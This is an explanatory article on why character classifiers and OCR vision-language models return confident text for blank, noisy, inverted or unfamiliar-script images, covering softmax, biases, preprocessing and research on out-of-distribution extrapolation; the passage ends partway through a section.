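# What text-recognition networks do with blank and unfamiliar images, and how training decides it

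## What a text-recognition network learns, and what its training leaves open

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of writing into text that a computer can store and search. Early systems cut a page into single characters and compared each one with features engineers had designed by hand. Current systems are neural networks, which learn the conversion from examples. A recogniser is any network trained this way. The simplest kind, a character classifier, takes a picture of one character and picks one symbol from a fixed list. Larger recognisers read a whole line or page, and many of the newest are vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input.

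Recognisers can also return text for images that contain none, or none they can read. A blank white page may yield a letter, a row of digits or a plausible sentence. This happens partly because training determines a recogniser's answers for only some images.

### Learning from labelled images

To train a recogniser, developers collect images and pair each one with its correct transcription. The network is a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. A training program feeds in an image, compares the output with the transcription and computes the loss, a number that is close to zero when the output is right and grows as the output gets further from the transcription. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and goes on to the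 next images. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the rule for choosing the steps is called the optimiser.

Take a classifier for the ten digits. Its input is a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers, and its output is ten scores. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* describes the smallest possible network of this size (for pictures of clothes, though the arithmetic is the same). The score for digit j is

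oⱼ = w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + bⱼ

where each x is a pixel value and each w a weight. That makes 7,840 weights for the ten digits together. The raw scores are the logits. The last term, bⱼ, is the bias, a learned constant that enters the score whatever the image contains. Deeper networks have biases inside their intermediate layers as well.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. In the chapter's three-class example, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits matter, so subtracting 5 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. A softmax classifier therefore cannot indicate that an image resembles none of its classes by giving them all low scores, and the closest it can come is to spread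 the probability evenly.

The usual loss for such a classifier is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the correct class is the one with probability 0.69, and 2.30 if it is the one with probability 0.10. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), so one step of training raises the right logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its predicted probability.

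The training distribution is the range of images that the training examples come from, together with how often each kind occurs. It can be narrow, as in the collection that Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) built in *EMNIST*. They started with 814,255 characters that Census employees and high-school students had written on standard forms. For each character, the conversion software fitted a box around the ink, centred the box in a square, added a narrow empty border and shrank the result to 28 by 28 pixels. The letters in the full set occur about as often as they do in English. Every label names a digit or a letter, and the set presumably contains no blank images, because the software needs ink to fit a box around.

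An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to a kind that is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. The term applies to the whole image. Patches of plain background are common in EMNIST images, but an image containing only plain background would be OOD.

### What the loss does not constrain

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, give the general form of the training objective. Gradient descent looks for the weights θ that minimise

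(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_θ is the network, ℓ is the loss on one example, and the sum runs over the N training pairs of image xᵢ and label yᵢ. Each term belongs to one training pair. There is no term for a blank image, or for random noise, unless somebody put one into the training set. Developers sometimes add a penalty on large weights, but the penalty refers to no particular image either.

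The training loss covers only the training examples, so it does not include even a new handwritten 4. The network reads the new 4 because it resembles many training 4s, and weights that lower the loss on those also work for it. The loss does not specify how similar an image must be for this to hold. Two networks can have the same training loss, even zero, and give different answers on every image that is unlike the training examples.

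In the small classifier above, the training signal for a weight is the value of its pixel multiplied by the error in the score. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, this product is always 0, so the weights attached to that pixel keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. Pixels in the empty border around the EMNIST characters are nearly always 0, so training hardly changes their weights. A stray mark there in a later image would affect the scores through these nearly untrained weights.

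*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for a one-layer network that learns to copy a single image. Any test image can be split into a part proportional to the training image and a remainder at right angles to it. After training by gradient descent, the network copies the proportional part correctly and multiplies the remainder by a random matrix left over from its starting weights. An image with no proportional part therefore comes out looking like white noise.

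More data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks to copy the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset. One was a convolutional network with 20 layers, which slide small filters across the image. The other two, with one layer and ten layers, were fully connected, so every unit draws on every pixel. All three copied new digits and blends of two digits well, but only the convolutional network copied images that were not digits reasonably well.

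All three networks had the same data and task, so architecture is the natural explanation for their differences. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, and a rule that copies one patch of a digit tends to work on a patch of anything. The one-layer network shows that the optimiser matters too, because infinitely many settings of its weights minimise the loss and gradient descent still arrives at a particular one. The experiment is indirect evidence about recognisers, since it tests copying rather than reading, but a copied image shows what function the network has learned, which a class label would hide.

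A network's response to unfamiliar images also depends on what its training examples have in common. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, examines a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 16 units that reads about 96% of new digits correctly. Given an image of random noise, the network confidently returned a 5. The lesson attributes much of this to the narrow training set-up, in which each image held one centred digit and the loss never favoured an unsure answer. The loss was the sum of squared differences between the ten outputs and their targets, not cross-entropy. The lesson also treats ten inactive outputs as a possible response to noise, so a softmax that forces a choice cannot fully explain the 5.

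That result comes from one noise image and one small network, so it shows that confident nonsense can happen but not how often. Across eight datasets, Kang and colleagues found that as inputs moved further from the training distribution, predictions often drifted towards a constant and the network's bias terms came to dominate the output. The output for an input is therefore not necessarily random just because the loss leaves it unconstrained.

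### Blank images, unfamiliar letter forms and unknown scripts

All of these can be OOD inputs, but they differ in what the correct answer is and in what makes it hard for the network to produce.

The correct transcription of a blank image is the empty string. A classifier with ten outputs, one for each digit, cannot return it. A recogniser that writes text piece by piece until it produces a stop signal can return it by stopping immediately. But it might not do so if every training image contained text, because no example would have paired an image with an immediate stop.

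When a known letter appears in an unfamiliar form, the correct answer is still among the network's possible outputs. The programmer Bert Hubert built a network with 26 outputs, one for each letter, for berthub.eu's tutorial series *Hello Deep Learning* and trained it on EMNIST letters. After 24 hours of training, it was right about 85% of the time, or over 95% if its second guess also counted. But when he tested it on a picture of his own writing, it kept getting the "h" wrong. Hubert first blamed his handwriting, then looked through the training images and found that they didn't include his form of "h", which is common in Europe. He left the network unchanged and changed his handwriting in the test picture to match the training letters.

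His diagnosis is plausible, but he based it on looking at the data and did not retrain the network with his own "h" added. The letters "h" and "n" were also already hard to tell apart among the ordinary examples. *A Survey of Historical Document Image Datasets* (2022) reports partly comparable evidence from handwritten digits in Swedish church records. Classifiers trained on two modern collections, MNIST and USPS, read at most 58.80% of the Swedish digits correctly, while training on the Swedish digits themselves gave 98.6%. *An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings* (2020) attributes most of the errors to handwriting styles that the modern collections lack. Since the ten possible answers were the same throughout, the way to handle unfamiliar forms is to train on more varied examples.

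More examples of known letters will not help a network read a symbol from an unknown script. A classifier with 26 Latin outputs, for example, has no correct output for a Georgian letter. The boundary is less sharp for VLMs, which may be able to output the right characters without being able to recognise them. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GlotOCR Bench* by giving GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. Accuracy did not change for 125 of 149 scripts, and the average gain was 0.7 percentage points. The measure counts only near-perfect transcriptions, so it would miss smaller improvements. Even so, the result suggests that the model mostly lacked the ability to match shapes to characters, which a list of characters does not provide.

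The formal definition of OOD that Kang and colleagues use fits only some of these inputs. They assume that the images change but the rule connecting an image to its correct label stays the same as in training. Hubert's "h" meets that condition, but a blank image given to a ten-digit classifier does not, because no label in the training set is correct for it. Findings about how networks behave on OOD inputs therefore may not apply to blank images.

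### What comes out

Recognisers respond to blank and unfamiliar images with random-looking characters, fluent invented text or nothing. Kargaran and colleagues measured roughly this split for 14 vision-language models on rendered text in 158 scripts, most of them rare in training data. Averaged over models and scripts, 12.5% of the outputs were in the right script, 68.4% were in another recognisable script and 6.0% were empty. The remaining 13.1% were what they call artifacts, mostly strings of repeated digits, loops of punctuation and leftover formatting codes. Every image contained text, so these figures are not rates for blank images.

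A character classifier naturally produces random-looking output because it has to choose a symbol and doesn't model which words are likely. The 5 it produced from random noise is a one-character example. The artifacts show that large models can produce similar output.

Fluent invented text is harder to catch because it looks like a successful reading. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable definition of hallucinated text as text that is linguistically plausible but that the image either contradicts or provides no direct visual evidence for. An "e" misread as a "c" on a damaged page is an ordinary recognition error, while a word that fits the context but appears nowhere on the page is a hallucination. By this definition, a sentence returned for a white page is hallucinated, and Hubert's "h" read as a similar letter would be a misreading.

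Some text in the wrong script reflects a real resemblance between scripts, such as Coptic rendered as Greek. Other substitutions have more to do with which scripts dominate the training data. Latin, Arabic and Devanagari together account for most of the wrong-script output. Kargaran and colleagues count all of the 68.4% as hallucination because they sorted outputs by script and did not judge whether the words made sense.

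The rate of empty output varied most from model to model. The open-weight model dots.ocr returned nothing for 42.1% of the images, while five other models had a rate of 0.0% on the same images. Empty output is the correct answer for a blank image. When the image shows an unknown script, it is a failure to read, but it puts no false text into an archive.

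## A blank image inside a character classifier, step by step

A digit classifier's ten probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is always 0.1 or more. The program reports the digit with the highest probability, even if the image is blank. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so ten logits of −50 give the same result as ten of +50, a probability of 0.1 for every digit. Even when all ten are tied, a program that picks the largest value returns a digit, often the first in the list.

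Developers can add a rejection threshold outside the network, a minimum probability below which the program discards the answer. Hugging Face's *Handwritten Digit Classifier (CNN)*, the documentation page for a network trained on MNIST, advises users to add one. A threshold of 0.9 would reject an even split of probability among the digits. Whether it also rejects a blank image depends on the logits the network computes for that image.

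### A worked example

This example uses a made-up network with round numbers. It distinguishes only "1", "7" and "8". The image has 28 by 28 pixels, with ink at 1 and background at 0. Two hidden units, A and B, lie between the pixels and the logits. Each unit multiplies the 784 pixels by its own weights, then adds up the products and a bias. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it; otherwise it outputs 0. A unit that follows this rule is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and its output is its activation.

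In an image with no ink, all the products are 0 and only the biases are left. Unit A has a bias of 0.5, so its activation is 0.5. Unit B has a bias of −0.2, so its activation is 0. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the two activations plus an output bias:

| Class | 0.5 and 0 times the output weights, plus the output bias | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0 + 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
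| "7" | 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 + 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| "8" | −1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 − 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.08 |

The network returns "1" with a probability of 0.72, and the pixel weights don't affect the result. In a real network, training adjusts the biases to reduce the loss on digits, and their effect on a blank image is a by-product. The biases may push the output towards the optimal constant solution, which is the output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same output for every image, but they don't have to.

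Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) proved in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* that when a network without biases is given an all-zero image, every layer outputs 0, so all the logits are 0 and every class gets the same probability. They also tested an all-zero image on ResNet, EfficientNet and ViT, three widely used image classifiers that do have biases. All three favored certain classes, EfficientNet less so and ViT heavily.

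Another of their experiments tested nearly blank digit images. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, with and without biases, then multiplied the pixel values of the test images by smaller and smaller factors. With biases, accuracy fell from 88.12% at full contrast to 42.84% at a factor of 0.025, and to 10.28% at 0.001, where even the brightest stroke is far too faint to see. Without biases, accuracy stayed at 88.27% throughout, because dimming the pixels shrinks all the logits in proportion and leaves their order unchanged. Adding low-contrast copies to the training set did not keep the networks with biases accurate at the smallest factors.

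The networks that scored 10.28% may have returned "7" every time. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,028 are sevens, so always returning "7" would score exactly 10.28%. This is only a guess, since the figure is an average over three training runs and Geng and colleagues do not name the digit.

Anyone can try an empty image on UC San Diego's *MNIST Digit Recognizer*, a web page where visitors draw a digit and a small network classifies it. Ink counts as 1 and paper as 0, so an empty canvas should give the network 784 zeros. The network averages the pixels down to 196 values and passes them through 100 hidden units to ten outputs. The page lists 20,600 learned weights, which equals 196 × 100 + 100 × 10, so the count includes no biases. If that count is complete and the hidden units are ReLUs, an empty canvas will produce ten equal probabilities, and the displayed digit will depend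 only on how the program breaks ties.

### The same image with the colours reversed

If all 784 pixels in the made-up example are 1 instead of 0, the image looks just as blank to a person. If the pixel weights average 0.01 for unit A and 0 for unit B, the total for unit A is 784 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 8.34, and unit B still outputs 0. The logits become 17.08, 0.1 and −8.64, and the probability of "1" rises above 0.9999999, which is too high for any practical threshold to reject. Even a uniform grey of 0.1 raises the probability from 0.72 to 0.94.

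A weight of 0.01 is small, but there are 784 of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the general rule that if every pixel changes by up to ε, a weighted sum over n pixels can change by as much as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The sum reaches that limit only if each pixel changes in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. In a uniform white image, all the pixels change in the same direction, so positive and negative weights partly cancel. If the weights of unit A averaged −0.01 instead, the unit would output 0, and the output biases alone would give probabilities of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. A white image can therefore produce very high confidence or very little, depending on a sum that training did not specifically constrain and that includes the nearly untrained weights at the edge of the image.

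A program can easily give a classifier a reversed image by mistake. Hugging Face's *MNIST*, another ready-trained digit classifier, is designed for white digits on a black background. Scanned pages usually have dark text on a light background, so a program has to invert them first. If it doesn't, an empty sheet of paper reaches the network as the all-ones image.

Many networks also rescale the pixels, so neither kind of blank image consists of zeros. The *Handwritten Digit Classifier* subtracts 0.1307 from every pixel and divides by 0.3081, which turns an all-black image into 784 values of −0.42 and an all-white one into 784 values of 2.82. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) set ink to 1.175 and the background to a different fixed value to bring the average input close to zero. After such scaling, the pixel weights affect the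 result for a blank image. The equal probabilities that Geng and colleagues proved for a network without biases would then appear for a uniform dark grey image, which the scaling turns into zeros, rather than for a black one.

Two experiments measured what reversal does when the image still contains a digit. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on ordinary MNIST digits. It read 99.21% of new digits correctly, but only 34.65% after they reversed the brightness. Its answers leaned towards "4" and "6". When they added shifted and mirrored copies of the digits to the training set, accuracy fell to 12.38% on reversed digits and stayed the same on normal ones. They repeated this several times with similar results. Adding variety to a training set therefore does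 not necessarily help with a kind of variation the set still lacks.

*On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) reports a similar drop in accuracy for a basic convolutional network, from 99.1% on normal digits to 29.0% on reversed ones. Over six training runs, accuracy on reversed digits varied by about 10 points either way, compared with 0.2 points on normal digits. Adding fixed filters that respond to light spots on dark and dark spots on light raised accuracy on reversed digits to 93.9%. The reversed digits kept their shapes and edges, so the ordinary networks' failures show how much they depended on background brightness, and a blank image has no shape to offset that dependence.

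### How preprocessing can turn an empty page into marks

So far every pixel has had exactly the same value. A real scan of an empty page contains slight noise, and the steps that prepare an image for the network can amplify it.

A common step is to scale each image separately, by subtracting its own average and dividing by its own standard deviation, so that faint and bold writing reach the network with equal contrast. Suppose the noise on an empty page has a standard deviation of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about half a grey level in an 8-bit image, too little to see. Dividing by 0.002 multiplies the noise by 500. An image with text might have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the same step multiplies its contrast by only about 3. Both images then have a standard deviation of 1, so the noise on the empty page varies as strongly as the writing. Fixed scaling avoids this because dividing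 every image by 0.3081 multiplies the contrast of each by the same factor, about 3.2.

A perfectly uniform image has a standard deviation of 0, and a program can't divide by 0, so it needs a minimum divisor. The minimum also limits how much the division amplifies noise. With a minimum of 0.05, the noise in the example is multiplied by 20 instead of 500 and stays faint.

Thresholding, or binarisation, can have an even stronger effect. It turns a grey image into pure black and white by comparing each pixel with a cut-off. A standard way to choose the cut-off is Otsu's method, which Wijffels dates to 1979 in the documentation of a software package for preparing scans. The method tries every possible cut-off and picks the one with the highest score. The score is the share of pixels below the cut-off, multiplied by the share above it and by the square of the difference between the two groups'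 average brightness.

An empty page might have 30% of its pixels at brightness 250, 50% at 251 and 20% at 252, where 255 is pure white. A cut between 250 and 251 scores 0.35, and a cut between 251 and 252 scores 0.30. Otsu's method chooses the higher-scoring cut, which turns 30% of the page black. The method does not test whether the two groups differ enough to be paper and ink. Only an image with a single brightness value avoids this problem, because its pixels can't be split into two groups. The brightness values of an empty page normally form one peak. Kuguoglu, in a programming tutorial, recommends the method for images with two peaks and warns that it may fail on others.

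Some later methods set a separate cut-off for each part of the page. According to a short glossary entry from LlamaIndex, a software company, Niblack's method can create noise in areas of uniform background, and Sauvola's reduces it by taking the local range of brightness into account. The entry gives no measurements, but its description fits how the methods work. Where brightness varies little, Niblack's cut-off stays close to the local average, while Sauvola's drops well below it, which keeps faint noise white.

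Preprocessing could change the speckle before it reaches the classifier. A box-fitting step like the one in the EMNIST conversion could enlarge a few stray dots until they filled the space meant for a character.

Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, applies Otsu's method internally. Its manual warns that the result can be poor when the page background is unevenly dark, and an older edition of the same page, preserved as Alibaba Cloud's *Improving the quality of the output*, adds that thresholding cannot remove certain kinds of noise. Tesseract can nevertheless return nothing, because it searches for areas of text before reading them. PyImageSearch's *Improving OCR Results with Basic Image Processing* (2021) describes an image with legible text on a difficult background, for which Tesseract's default mode returned an empty result. Treating the whole image as a single word was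 one of the few settings that produced any output. *Why Your Tesseract OCR Results Suck (and How to Fix Them Fast)*, a second-hand guide to the program, reports that large margins around a lone character can also lead to an "empty page" result.

A discussion on Tesseract's user forum, *How to prevern Tesseract from interpreting noise as characters*, suggests that the settings matter for empty pages too. Iain, a participant, found two peaks in the brightness of his scans and suspected that ink was showing through from the back of the paper. Otsu's method would then find a real division between light and dark, but the dark part would not be text on that page. Another participant, Zdenko Podobny, ran Tesseract on an image from the discussion, got no words and suggested that the parameters might be the problem. He also recommended detecting empty pages before OCR. Iain already did this by counting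 a page as text only if its brightness values included a dark enough peak.

### Digit networks tested on noise

Published tests of digit classifiers have mostly used noise instead of uniform images, so they are most relevant to empty pages whose noise has been through per-image scaling or thresholding.

Hendrycks and Gimpel give the most detailed figures in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units on MNIST until it misread only 1.69% of new digits. Then they gave it five kinds of image without MNIST digits and recorded the probability it assigned to its top answer. They also calculated how often a randomly chosen MNIST image would get a higher top probability than a randomly chosen non-MNIST image. A score of 50% would mean the probability was useless for telling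 them apart.

| Input | Average top probability | Digit image scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Printed letters (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| Handwritten characters from other alphabets (Omniglot) | 86% | 96% |
| Black-and-white photographs | 87% | 95% |

Here "uniform noise" means that every pixel gets a random value, with all values equally likely. The network's average confidence on this noise was 83%, but almost every real digit scored higher, so a well-chosen threshold would have rejected most of the noise. A threshold would have worked less well on Gaussian noise, and worst on printed letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In a ten-way softmax, a top logit that leads all the others by 5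 gets a probability of 0.94.

*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes a similar test on a smaller network, with two layers of 64 units and over 97% accuracy on new digits. The test images were either random pixels or MNIST digits with their pixels shuffled, which destroys the shapes but keeps the amount of ink. The network gave most of these images a top probability above 0.5 and some above 0.9. Since this included the shuffled digits, a confident answer doesn't require an unusual amount of ink. A modified version of the network, whose units output almost nothing on inputs far from the training data, gave nearly all the noise images a top probability of 0.1, an even split across the ten digits. So a softmax can produce an even split if the layers below supply equal logits. On handwritten letters, however, the modified network behaved much like the ordinary one and rejected only some of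 the images.

Other reports also describe high confidence, but in less detail. According to *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020), ordinary MNIST networks generally classify a noise image with a probability above 0.9. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* mentions a photograph classifier that labelled roughly 70% of random-noise images as horses with high confidence, so the answers can also cluster on one class.

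Some confident answers to noise may come from chance arrangements of pixels that resemble parts of characters. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes a network trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 by 9 pixels, each either black or white, and tested on images drawn at random from the 2⁸¹ possible ones. The images that received the highest confidence were noisy, but they all had features that resembled parts of digits. A perfectly uniform image contains no strokes, so a confident answer to it comes from the biases and, if the background value is not 0, from the sums of the pixel weights.

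## Two accounts of what happens far from the training data

Two general results about neural networks on inputs far from their training data seem to contradict each other. According to a 2018 theorem, an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some class as an image's pixel values keep growing. Kang and colleagues found in experiments that predictions drift towards a constant, usually an unsure one, as inputs become less familiar. The difference matters for blank and unreadable images because a program can filter out an unsure answer but not a certain one.

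### Why scaling up an image makes a ReLU network certain

The theorem depends on the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes. A hidden unit is on while its total is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, each logit is a plain weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. When a unit switches, the weights in that sum change. The network therefore divides the space of all possible images into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and inside each region its logits follow one formula:

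f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the image, a holds one constant per class, which comes from the biases, and V is a table of weights with one row per class. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise affine.

Multiplying every pixel by a growing factor α moves the image along a straight line away from the all-zero image. Because these regions are convex, a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin.

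Suppose the logits of two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants. At a scale of 1, the gap between the logits is 0.2 and the leading class has a probability of 0.55. At a scale of 10, the gap is 2 and the probability is 0.88. At a scale of 50, the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the general version in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If no region's table V has two identical rows, then for almost any image x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε on the image αx. This probability tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

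"Almost any" excludes the directions in which two classes tie exactly for the steepest slope, and the all-zero image, which has no direction. The condition on V rules out regions where two logits change in the same way. The three-class example in the previous section violates this condition when unit A has negative weights, because both hidden units are then off and further brightening changes nothing. Hein and colleagues consider such a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. In a network with hundreds of hidden units, all of them are unlikely to stay off.

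Adjusting the softmax after training doesn't remove the problem. Developers often divide all logits by a constant, the temperature, to make a classifier less confident. With a temperature of 10, the network in the example still reaches 0.99995, but at a scale of 500 instead of 50. A rejection threshold also fails, because the probability eventually passes any threshold below 1.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, in which every logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. When an input is far from all the training examples, every logit is close to 0 and every class gets nearly the same probability. The modified digit network in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, which split its probability evenly among the digits when given noise, works on a similar principle. High confidence far from the training data is therefore a property of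 the architecture that not all classifiers share.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn against automatically extending it to the smooth units that many newer networks use. One such unit, the GELU, is a smooth relative of the ReLU that becomes linear for large positive totals and approaches zero for large negative ones. The output of the GELU network they measured grew in both directions, although the unit's shape might suggest that it would grow in one and flatten in the other.

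Layer normalisation, which is common in the transformers inside vision-language models, makes a bigger difference. It rescales a layer's activations to a fixed average and spread, so later layers receive values of limited size however large the input is. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, a 2025 paper, claims that a single such layer is enough. If the logits are limited, the probability can't get arbitrarily close to 1. But the limit could still be high, and a logit gap of 10 is enough for near-certainty.

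### High confidence within the pixel range

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot grow indefinitely. Other kinds of input have no such limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to the case where only part of the input grows, such as the time over which a model forecasts a disease. It reports that the limiting behaviour already appears a few years beyond the observed time points.

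For images, it matters in practice whether a network becomes certain before the pixels reach their limit. Hein and colleagues tested this with images in which every pixel had a random value between 0 and 1. For each image, they searched for the smallest factor by which they could multiply the pixel values to raise the network's top probability to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on photographed house numbers.

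Most of these enlarged images were invalid because some of their pixels exceeded 1, so Hein and colleagues also tested enlarged images with every value above 1 reduced to 1. The digit network's top probability was still above 95% for 98.7% of these images. For the other two networks, the share was 99.9%. Limiting pixel values therefore does little to prevent high confidence on high-contrast noise.

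The clipped images may also be the closest thing to a published test of a white page. Multiplying random values by 28.1 pushes about 96% of them past the maximum. If Hein and colleagues clipped the images at the same factors, the house-number network received almost pure white images with scattered coloured specks, and it was confident about nearly all of them. The digit images were less extreme, because a factor of 1.5 turns a third of the pixels pure white and leaves the rest random.

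A search can also easily find meaningless images that a network confidently classifies as digits. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such images using a version of LeNet with ReLU units that misread 0.94% of new digits. They started with images of random pixels and used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes small random changes and keeps the images that score best for each digit. Within 50 rounds, every run had produced images for all ten digits that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like static, and every pixel was within the normal range.

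When Nguyen and colleagues made the algorithm draw regular patterns instead of separate pixels, the images contained more strokes but were still unrecognisable. Those that scored as "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those that scored as "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. These features help separate one digit from another, and they were enough for the network without a complete digit. The loss rewards telling the ten digits apart and never requires the network to check that the image is a digit, which is Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for the result. A class can occupy a far larger part of the space of images than its training examples do.

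Networks that differed only in their random starting weights shared some of the features. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the pattern images from one digit network to another, the second chose the same digit for 46% of them on average, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They also tried adding the fooling images to the training set as an eleventh class. After 15 rounds of this, the algorithm still found new images that the latest digit network classified with 99.99% confidence.

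These results show that the pixel range contains regions where the network makes confident predictions, and that a search finds them quickly. They don't show how often an empty page or a smudge would fall into one, because such images aren't optimised to produce a confident prediction.

### Drift towards the label frequencies

Kang and colleagues studied unoptimised inputs. They compared each network's output with the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best output a network could give if it had to give the same one for every input.

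For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the OCS is the list of label frequencies in the training set. Suppose 80% of the training images show class A and 20% show class B, and the network has to give the same probabilities every time. An even split has an average loss of 0.69. Giving A a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.64, because the network pays heavily whenever the answer is B. Giving A exactly 0.8 has a loss of 0.50, and no other constant does better. In general, if class k makes up a share pₖ of the labels and the network always gives it probability qₖ, the average loss is

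−Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

and this is smallest when every qₖ equals pₖ.

The MNIST training set contains between 5,421 and 6,742 images of each digit, with fives the rarest and ones the most common. Its OCS is therefore close to an even split, with "1" the most probable digit at 0.112. For a classifier trained on letters in their English proportions, the most probable character would be "e", at around one in eight. Either network would still return a character, but a confidence threshold would easily reject it. For a recogniser that writes text token by token, the corresponding output also depends on the tokens it has already written.

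Kang and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets, including photographs, faces, skin lesions and product reviews. They used convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. There were three losses, one for classification, one for predicting rewards and one for predicting a number together with its uncertainty. They trained each network five times and tested it on altered or different inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects that had appeared only as photographs in training, and skin lesions from patients in another country.

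To measure how unfamiliar a set of images was, they trained a simple classifier to tell the set apart from the training images, using features from an existing image network. The OOD score was the classifier's average confidence that the new images were new. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. They measured the distance between a prediction and the OCS with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same. With ten equally common classes, a completely certain prediction is at a distance of 2.3 from the OCS.

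As the OOD score rose, the predictions generally moved closer to the OCS across all three losses and both architectures. Confident answers that cancel out across classes cannot explain this result, because Kang and colleagues calculated the distance for each input before averaging. Networks that predicted a number with its uncertainty gave larger uncertainty values as the inputs became less familiar, so unfamiliar inputs do not simply make all outputs smaller.

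The main experiments don't cover the transformers that now process images, because the only transformer they included read text. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network got wrong, to strengthen the shift. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence anyway, and that alone would bring the predictions closer to the OCS. The OOD score also measures how easily a classifier can tell two sets apart, which isn't always how hard the new set is to read. Kang and colleagues note that a subset of the training images with one distinctive feature could score high even if the network handled it perfectly.

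### Why the drift happens, and when it fails

Kang and colleagues looked for the cause inside networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used rotated digits and noisy photographs as unfamiliar inputs and measured the signal that each layer computed from the previous layer's activations, before adding the bias. In later layers, this signal became weaker as the rotation or noise increased.

After training, a layer's weights make it respond strongly to only the few combinations of incoming activations that were useful on the training images. Unfamiliar images produce activations that match these combinations less well, so less of the signal gets through. The biases don't depend on the input, so they don't shrink, and after several layers they make up most of the output.

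This would explain a drift towards some constant, but not why the constant resembles the OCS. To test the resemblance, Kang and colleagues set the activations at one of the final layers to zero and ran the rest of the network. The output closely matched the OCS, both for a classifier and for a network that predicted rewards. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and in smaller networks with different kinds of normalisation.

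Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis supports part of this explanation for a simplified network with two classes, ReLU units and no biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If such a network is deep and wide, training concentrates each layer's weights on almost a single direction. If the activations for unfamiliar images have only a small component along that direction at even one layer, the final output is small. They hypothesize but do not prove that unfamiliar images meet this condition. Their reason is that training never adjusts the network to such images.

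They then added a bias to the last layer and showed that its value depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The bias approximates the OCS if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but it may not if most of them belong to one class.

Two experiments went against the pattern. The first used digits that a program had altered to mislead a classifier. These were less familiar than ordinary digits by the OOD score, but the network's predictions moved further from the OCS, and the signal grew stronger in every layer. Altering digits this way probably pushes the activations towards the combinations that the weights respond to, which would also explain fooling images.

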